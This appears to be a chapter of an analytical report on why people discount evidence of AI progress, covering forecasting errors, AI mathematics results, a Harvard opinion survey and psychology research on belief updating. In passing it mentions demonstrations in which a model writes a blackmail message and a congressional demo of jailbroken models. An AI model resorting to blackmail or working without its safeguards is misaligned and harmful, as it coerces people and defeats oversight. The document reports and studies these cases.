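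Real incidents seem to have prompted some legislators to act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Office of Rep. Lieu later cited such incidents in arguing for legislation, including proposals that would require a federal department to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours. However, introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and the House bill's sponsors may have wanted such powers before the hack.

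### Steven Byrnes on informed optimists

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that even well-designed, concrete demonstrations often fail to persuade technically informed optimists. When a model misbehaves, they can examine its code, training and instructions and explain why it was bound to act that way. Because an algorithm always follows its code, some explanation is always available, and behaviour that few would have predicted can look obvious afterwards. The optimists conclude that nothing surprising has happened and see no reason to change their minds.

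Byrnes thinks these optimists are wrong about the danger, but often for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Some expect that nobody would be foolish enough to run a dangerous system, or that managers or governments would step in. Watching a model write a blackmail message cannot correct a mistaken belief about managers. Demonstrations are useful for people with mistaken beliefs about what models do, and Byrnes suggests quoting real predictions that the demonstration proves wrong.

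One respondent accepted Byrnes's caricature of the unmoved optimist as a fair account of their own position. They said a natural example of a failure they considered almost impossible would change their mind, but they would learn nothing from seeing a model pursue a goal that somebody had told it to pursue. Another thought the existing demonstrations were too weak. They said that someone who laughs at the idea of a gun will believe in it once you shoot an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that this would work on some people, but not on those who trust institutions to prevent disaster, since only a real disaster could prove them wrong. A third critic worried that if people could gain influence by warning of dangers they could not demonstrate, false warnings would bring as much influence as true ones.

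The first critic is right about the logic. By Bayes' rule, if optimists and pessimists were equally sure that a model with no alternative would resort to blackmail, seeing it happen should change neither side's mind. But people can explain a result afterwards that they did not expect. Demonstrators can check what the audience expected by asking them to write down a prediction first.

Active Site's trial shows how well recording forecasts in advance can work. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had estimated that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 and 9 people, but only 4 and 5 did. Because their forecasts were on record, they could hardly claim to have expected this result. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.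 According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. This surprise was reassuring, but the method would work equally well for an alarming one.

### A survey at Harvard, and what is missing about officials

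*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how a live audience's views on AI risk changed. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard on why advanced AI might destroy humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

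The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
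|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard or read most about the arguments changed their answers least, but this does not clearly support Byrnes, because the survey did not measure how well they understood AI models. Someone who already knew Soares's case may have kept their answer because they heard nothing new. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that such events make experts more sceptical.

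The survey has larger weaknesses too. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and already put the risk far higher than AI researchers did in a 2023 survey, where the median was 5%. The survey had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, when the effect might have faded. The survey also measured how people respond to arguments in a talk, and they may respond differently to a demonstration.

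Officials have seen many AI demonstrations. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) describes live displays in a congressional office building in February 2025. CivAI has presented to federal standards staff and state lawmakers, according to Pluribus News. In April 2026, House members watched a closed-door demonstration of AI models without safeguards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

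There is very little evidence of how these events affected officials' beliefs. It consists mainly of remarks such as Hiregowdara's that an office was "shocked", which come from people who wanted that reaction. Shock may not last, and a shocked official may have no power or wish to act. CivAI could have learned more from its two dozen visits by asking each office for its estimates beforehand and again a few weeks later, and by choosing at random which offices to visit first. With about 12 offices in each group, it could have detected only a large effect, but the results would still have been better evidence than the organisers' impressions.

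## Forecasters who saw AI progress and still predicted too little

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and programming. They knew what AI could do when they made their estimates, so they were wrong about how fast it would improve. Because they gave numbers and dates, anyone can check their doubts afterwards, which is rarely possible with officials' doubts. However, before Active Site's laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did.

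### Two early forecasts and how to score them

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they had forecast.

The following year the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated long-term dangers and debated their answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in the middle of 2025 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

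A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One bad score does not prove bias, because a forecaster who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to occur. Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias. Although both groups scored badly, the difference between 2.3% and 8.6% can change a decision. By the weather forecasters' rule, a precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying at 8.6% but not at 2.3%.

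### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviews more recent forecasts. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Many of his figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that he joined in August 2025.

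| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
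| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of problems from programming contests. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both, so the typical forecaster underestimated progress by more than he did. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI, which runs it. Even if that funding led to inflated scores, inflation cannot explain much of the rise, because models have since solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

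The review is not a random sample of forecasts. Todd started with informal estimates from an article he had written in March 2025, then added his answers to the panel and some well-known predictions by other people. He had argued in the article that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports his own argument, though he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

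The timing of the review also favoured his conclusion. He published it in October 2026, when most of these questions still had two months to run. A forecast of 32% is proved wrong as soon as a model scores well above it, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline, so an early review will find more of the forecasts that were too low. For example, Todd had predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may prove too optimistic. The FrontierMath forecast missed by far too much for timing to explain it, but timing may have affected the overall tally.

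The errors were also related. A model that gets better at reasoning will probably improve at mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so three low forecasts may have the same cause. In three of Todd's own five formal forecasts, the result fell inside the range he had given, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If he meant each range to have a 90% chance of containing the result, he would miss at least two of the five about 8% of the time by chance, and more often if the questions were related.

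His verdict on company leaders is generous. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. Taking 18 months triples the wait, which matters a great deal to anyone planning around the promise. Company leaders also gain from optimism because it attracts investors.

*AI 2027*, a scenario written in 2025 to describe unusually rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But the scenario was too fast overall. Todd reports that events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

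He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so he often picked a number halfway between, which was reasonable at the time. He also expected test scores to rise by a constant amount, when they were closer to rising by a constant factor. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 10% four years after the starting point, while one who doubles the score each year will expect 32%. People make similar mistakes in experiments on exponential growth.

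### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

People can agree about what AI does now and still expect very different futures. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated, when AI would match a skilled expert at eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded thought it would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

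*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part. The gap between the two groups may be wider than it looks, because Sacher and colleagues excluded adults who answered "don't know", an option staff did not have. Between 12% and 21% of adults gave that answer, depending on the question. With them included, only about 31% to 34% of adults expected such a discovery by 2030. When the pollster repeated the questions in September with a new sample, the 39% rose to 44%.

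The agreement about the present is also limited. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of staff. Both groups may have described their own jobs accurately, since much of the work at an AI company suits the tools unusually well. Someone who mainly uses AI to tidy emails has less reason to expect radical change. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory."

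The groups also differed over how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030. Employed adults said 28% on average, and staff said 75%. If AI did 28% of a person's work instantly, that person could get through 1 ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 1.4 times as much, and at 75%, four times as much. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. The American economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, so if the model is right, even the adults' answers imply unusually fast growth.

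Neither group's forecast for 2030 can be scored yet. Anthropic's staff work with new models every day, but people who expect little from AI are unlikely to take a job there, and many employees will become richer if the company succeeds. Todd's findings are a reason to choose a higher estimate than the public's, though they don't show how much higher.

Independent forecasters gave much later dates for a broader goal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll on when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

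These dates don't necessarily show discounting. The question covers every such occupation, so a single one where AI lagged would delay the date by years, even if AI had overtaken people in all the others. A forecaster could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still answer 2050. The poll also came before most of the year's results in mathematics, which changed some people's minds.

### Mathematics, from a withdrawn claim to the Riemann hypothesis

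In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

This false alarm gave people good reason to doubt the next claim, which was also wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof on Christmas morning that he believed was the first solution to an open Erdős problem found by AI alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run its Gemini model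 on 700 problems marked as open. The model found four new solutions and nine forgotten old ones, so about 70% of its successes were already in print. People who heard that winter that AI had solved an Erdős problem were right to suspect that a person had already solved it.

A search of the literature could settle this doubt. On 4 January Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to another problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so it was unlikely that someone had already published a disproof without anyone noticing. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that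 he would have recommended the proof to a top journal "without any hesitation".

OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions for special cases. For 42% there is a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, less than 1%, in the first few days, whereas a year earlier it had withdrawn all ten of its claims.

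The model fully solved roughly 6% of the approximately 4,000 problems it had attempted. Its failures don't make its correct proofs any less valid, though that success rate would be poor for an assistant that has to answer every question.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly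 good at finding counterexamples.

According to Todd, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. Hardly anyone had forecast this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem such as one of these, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

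The researchers had some reason for doubt in 2024, because the best models had just solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems, and finding a new proof is harder than answering a question somebody has already answered. A wait of 30 years was harder to justify, because models had gone from 7% to more than 90% on the MATH test in about three years. Progress would have had to slow sharply, and the only obvious reason to expect that was that the models would now need to find answers nobody knew.

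Some mathematicians' predictions were closer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu recalls finding nearly all the major open problems of group theory on OpenAI's list. Wu had expected such a day, but "maybe something like one year later". Other mathematicians were still arguing that the problems solved in their own fields were not very important.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

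Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI advance in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks much of AI research is similar.

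Whether Patel revised his forecast too far depends on how closely mathematics resembles other work. Suppose someone gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and thought the year's proofs were three times as likely if it was coming as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, that person should now give it about a 43% chance. Patel went further, but he also had other evidence, including METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

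On Patel's podcast, two researchers debated how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it above 50%, but they agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

### Forecasts that were too bold

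Anyone who expected slow progress in 2021 could point to decades of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, starts with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. The catalogue lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often bold forecasts fail. Still, Simon and Newell were leading researchers, and a sensible forecaster would have lowered later estimates because of their record, much as the Army remembered Langley's failure when the Wrights wrote to it.

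More recent errors were often about jobs and products. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits the forecast was wrong. Bolt writes for a conservative site and uses the case to argue against alarm about AI, but Hinton had no obvious reason to make a false admission. Part of his mistake was to treat reading scans as the whole job. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses.

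In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none. A car that handles most journeys well still needs a driver if it fails dangerously on a few of them, so an impressive ride was weak evidence about when cars could run without a driver. Driverless taxis later became an ordinary service in several American cities, mostly through another company, Waymo.

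These failures are compatible with the ones Todd describes. Forecasters have recently been too cautious about test scores, while many of the boldest failed predictions were about what would happen to workers and roads. Revenue does not fit neatly into either group, because it depends on customers as well as models, and superforecasters underestimated it too.

### Whether people and organisations set the pace

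Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for the difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check, so on this view the proofs are weak evidence of how soon AI could run a hospital.

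In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might have misunderstood it, since it differs from the claim that AI is weak. A series of better models would not refute their view, and evidence that hospitals, courts and factories were reorganising around AI within a few years would count against it much more.

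Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first, and the large improvements came decades later, when owners rearranged their machines to suit the motors. But some technologies need little rearrangement. Offices did not have to reorganise to use the Xerox 914, and within months they were making far more copies than anyone had forecast.

Evidence about AI adoption is mixed. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American firms' predictions of their AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. Most of the forecasters Todd reviews expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he says they were right.

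People can also accept that AI can do a task and still not want it to. Anthropic (2026) surveyed almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Yet even for the tasks at which they rated AI highest, nearly half wanted no AI involved in their own work. Some may have feared for their jobs and others may have enjoyed the work, and a more capable model would not persuade either group.

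In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results in mathematics, but he expects some once people understand the ideas in them. He thinks critics who dwell on the lack of uses misunderstand how mathematics eventually feeds into science and technology.

A reader who used AI at work told Patel that the essay did not match what he saw there. Patel (2026) partly agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepting that GPT-6 could not do all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Both could be right if AI research turns out to be easier to automate than the reader's work.

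The argument about adoption is weakest where few people have to change. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it lets AI make diagnoses, but a criminal needs only a model and a target. Attackers were using AI agents widely by autumn 2026. AI companies can also adopt their own models without waiting for customers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. If it did, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits and job losses, but not the arrival of more capable models.

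## Psychological explanations of discounting

Since the 1960s psychologists have measured how people change their minds, mostly by giving students short problems to solve alone. Because the experimenters set the problems, they know the right answers and can tell whether people give the evidence too little weight. But generals and investors decide in groups, with advisers and weeks to think, so the results may not apply to them.

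Four findings might explain discounting. People revise their beliefs too slowly, underestimate exponential growth, judge evidence by whether it suits them, and lose trust in sources that have been wrong or have something to sell.

### Bags of coloured chips

The American psychologist Ward Edwards studied slow updating with bags of poker chips. In an example of the task, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

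A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. That leaves four red chips, and the odds in favour of the mostly red bag are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1,

which is a probability of about 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. A single red chip would justify 70%, so a person who gives that answer has learned no more from twelve chips than they should have learned from one.

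Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, wrote that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that this shortfall stayed about the same as participants saw more poker chips drawn from a bag, and was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence. Edwards thought that people understood what each chip showed well enough but were bad at combining the evidence from several chips.

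Participants may also have distrusted the experimenter. *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) reports that the draws in these experiments were often not random, because the experimenter could find a chip of the desired colour by touch. Suppose a participant suspects that one chip in three has the opposite colour from the one a fair draw would have produced. The right answer then drops from 97% to about 75%, which is in the middle of the range of participants' typical answers. Corner and colleagues simulated a participant with even stronger suspicions and reproduced the main experimental findings. Distrust could therefore explain the results, but one chip in three is a lot of cheating to suspect in a routine experiment. They proposed letting participants draw the chips themselves, which would be a good test.

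*The importance of being conservative* argues more generally that slow updating can be an advantage. Evidence is often unreliable, and separate items often share a source, so a person who applies Bayes' rule as if every item were sound and independent will become too confident. Editors made this mistake when they counted each newspaper's silence about the Wrights as independent evidence.

### Overreaction to weak evidence

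People can update too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people single pieces of evidence of 16 different strengths. When the evidence justified more than about 67% confidence, people adjusted their confidence too little. When it justified less than 60%, they adjusted too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. On the curve fitted to their answers, evidence that justifies 95% confidence produces about 88%, while evidence that justifies 52% produces about 53%.

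The same curve predicts a response of about 68% to a single 70% chip, which is a very small error. Edwards was therefore probably right that the much larger errors in his experiments came from adding the chips up. In another part of the experiment, people again responded too little to the number of signals they received. When they could buy evidence, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

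Experienced people with money at stake make similar errors. In more than five million sports bets, Augenblick and colleagues found that prices moved too much early in a match, when news reveals little about the result, and too little near the end. Share option prices showed the same pattern. Bastianello and Imas (2025) note in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly show overreaction, whereas experiments like Edwards's mostly show underreaction. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes limited attention as one reason. On this account, people start from how much evidence is usually worth and adjust only partly for the evidence in front of them.

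Theranos's investors fit this pattern, since a drop of blood and some admiring articles were weak evidence but influenced them greatly. Edwards's explanation fits the British War Office better, since officials there acted as though further witnesses to the Wrights' flights would add no evidence. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein model a related mistake, in which people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event are strong evidence together. An investor who averages the evidence from two independent successes, instead of combining it, will be no more confident after the second than after the first.

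Slow updating means giving too little weight to evidence one has taken in. It therefore cannot explain why the American Board of Ordnance and Fortification refused the Wrights in 1905, because the board had hardly looked at their evidence.

### Straight lines through curves

Something that doubles every six months will be 16 times as large after two years. A person who sees it double in the first six months and assumes it will keep growing by the same amount every six months will expect it to be 5 times as large.

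| Months | Doubling every six months | Straight line through the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 5 |
| 36 | 64 | 7 |

The two forecasts are still close after a year, so a forecaster who uses the straight line may not notice the error until it is large.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend rising series by intuition, from numbers or graphs. Often two-thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the right answer, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Most people shown numbers behaved as though the exponent, which sets the speed of growth, were a fifth of its true size. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which grows about 2.7-fold at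 each step and reaches 22,026 five steps later. Someone who made the same error with this series would multiply by only 1.22 each time and arrive at about 400. People in the 1975 experiments did even worse with graphs. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that a longer series did not help.

Later studies confirmed that people underestimate exponential growth and found ways to reduce the error. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) described the same fast-spreading disease to two groups and asked for a forecast, for which the right answer was close to a million cases.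 The median forecast was 15,000 in the group told that cases grew by 26% a day and 256,000 in the group told that cases doubled every three days.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans conducted in March 2020. In the first, participants underestimated the previous five days' growth in Covid cases by 46%. In the third, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who first had to estimate the number on four intermediate dates gave final forecasts 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. They also supported social distancing somewhat more, which suggests that underestimating growth can affect what people want governments to do.

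This explanation fits Benjamin Todd's low AI forecasts well, because he admits making this error. It is less clear whether it fits other professional forecasters. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal rules, whereas a forecaster with a spreadsheet can extend a curve exactly. The forecaster still has to decide whether the growth will last, and most exponential growth eventually slows.

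In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress was already slowing. METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, had described an exponential trend since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. Later evidence went against that curve. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were, and in February someone who fully understood exponential growth could still have expected a slowdown.

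The bias cannot explain most of the older cases, because they involved no growing series to misread. The consultants who advised IBM against the photocopier assumed that offices would go on making 20 copies a day, and arithmetic could not have corrected that assumption. The bias also cannot explain forecasts that were too high, such as Elon Musk's forecast of a million driverless taxis.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

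The best-known experiment on motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies invented for the experiment, one showing that the death penalty deterred murder and the other showing that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result, so that a preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

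Each group thought the study supporting its side was more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more in favour of it, and opponents said they had become more against it.

Differing prior beliefs could explain the ratings even if no reader was motivated to reach a particular conclusion. A physicist who reads about a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the apparatus. Suppose that a study has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one gets it 50% of the time. The study reports that the death penalty deters murder. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 90% sure of the deterrent effect should think there is a 62% chance that the study is sound, while a reader who gave the effect a 10% chance should think there is a 26% chance.

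The same reasoning does not so easily explain why the groups moved apart. In the example, the study should raise the first reader's belief in deterrence from 90% to 95% and the second's from 10% to 21%. An equally good study with the opposite result should then return both readers to their original beliefs. Gerber and Green, in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999), show that much of the supposed evidence for biased reading is compatible with Bayes' rule once people's prior beliefs are taken into account. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), go further and describe more complicated sets of beliefs that would lead rational readers to move apart.

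The groups may not have moved apart. Lord and colleagues had asked the students how much their views had changed. Miller and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, also measured attitudes directly before and after the reading, and these measures did not show the groups moving apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found no sign that contrary evidence pushed people further from the position it supported. The finding that people rate unwelcome evidence as weaker has held up much better.

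Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues separated motive from prior belief by assigning the motive at random in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, read the file of a real lawsuit and tried to agree on a settlement. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. The students had no earlier opinion about the case, so having a side must have affected how they read the file.

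The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had a stake in the gunnery dispute, because Sims was criticising its equipment. Its officers had also seen guns miss for decades, so prior belief may explain some of their doubt, but it is a weaker excuse for not repeating the test at sea. Motivated reasoning can also lead people to believe a claim. Walgreens feared losing the Theranos machine to a rival, so it had a reason to want the machine to work.

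An interest in the outcome does not make a person's argument wrong. Captain Johnson had an obvious interest in defending the Navy in 1921, but he said which improvements in aircraft would prove him mistaken, which someone reasoning from loyalty alone would be unlikely to do. Motive also poorly explains why superforecasters gave low estimates of AI progress, since they gain from being accurate.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

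In Aesop's fable, villagers stop answering a boy who has cried wolf too often. Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an unpleasant shock, cancelled it and threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time, though people who are less afraid may still take the same precautions.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms and the places they hit. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places). They did not observe whether people took shelter, and areas with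 many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

Other researchers found that false alarms had weaker effects. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. The first had largely spared South Carolina after an evacuation order, but few residents gave that false alarm as a reason for staying the second time. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, and gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. People followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

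People are right to lose some trust in warnings after false alarms. If three in four tornado warnings are wrong, a householder should treat the next one as a 25% chance of a tornado, which is still high enough to justify spending half an hour in the cellar.

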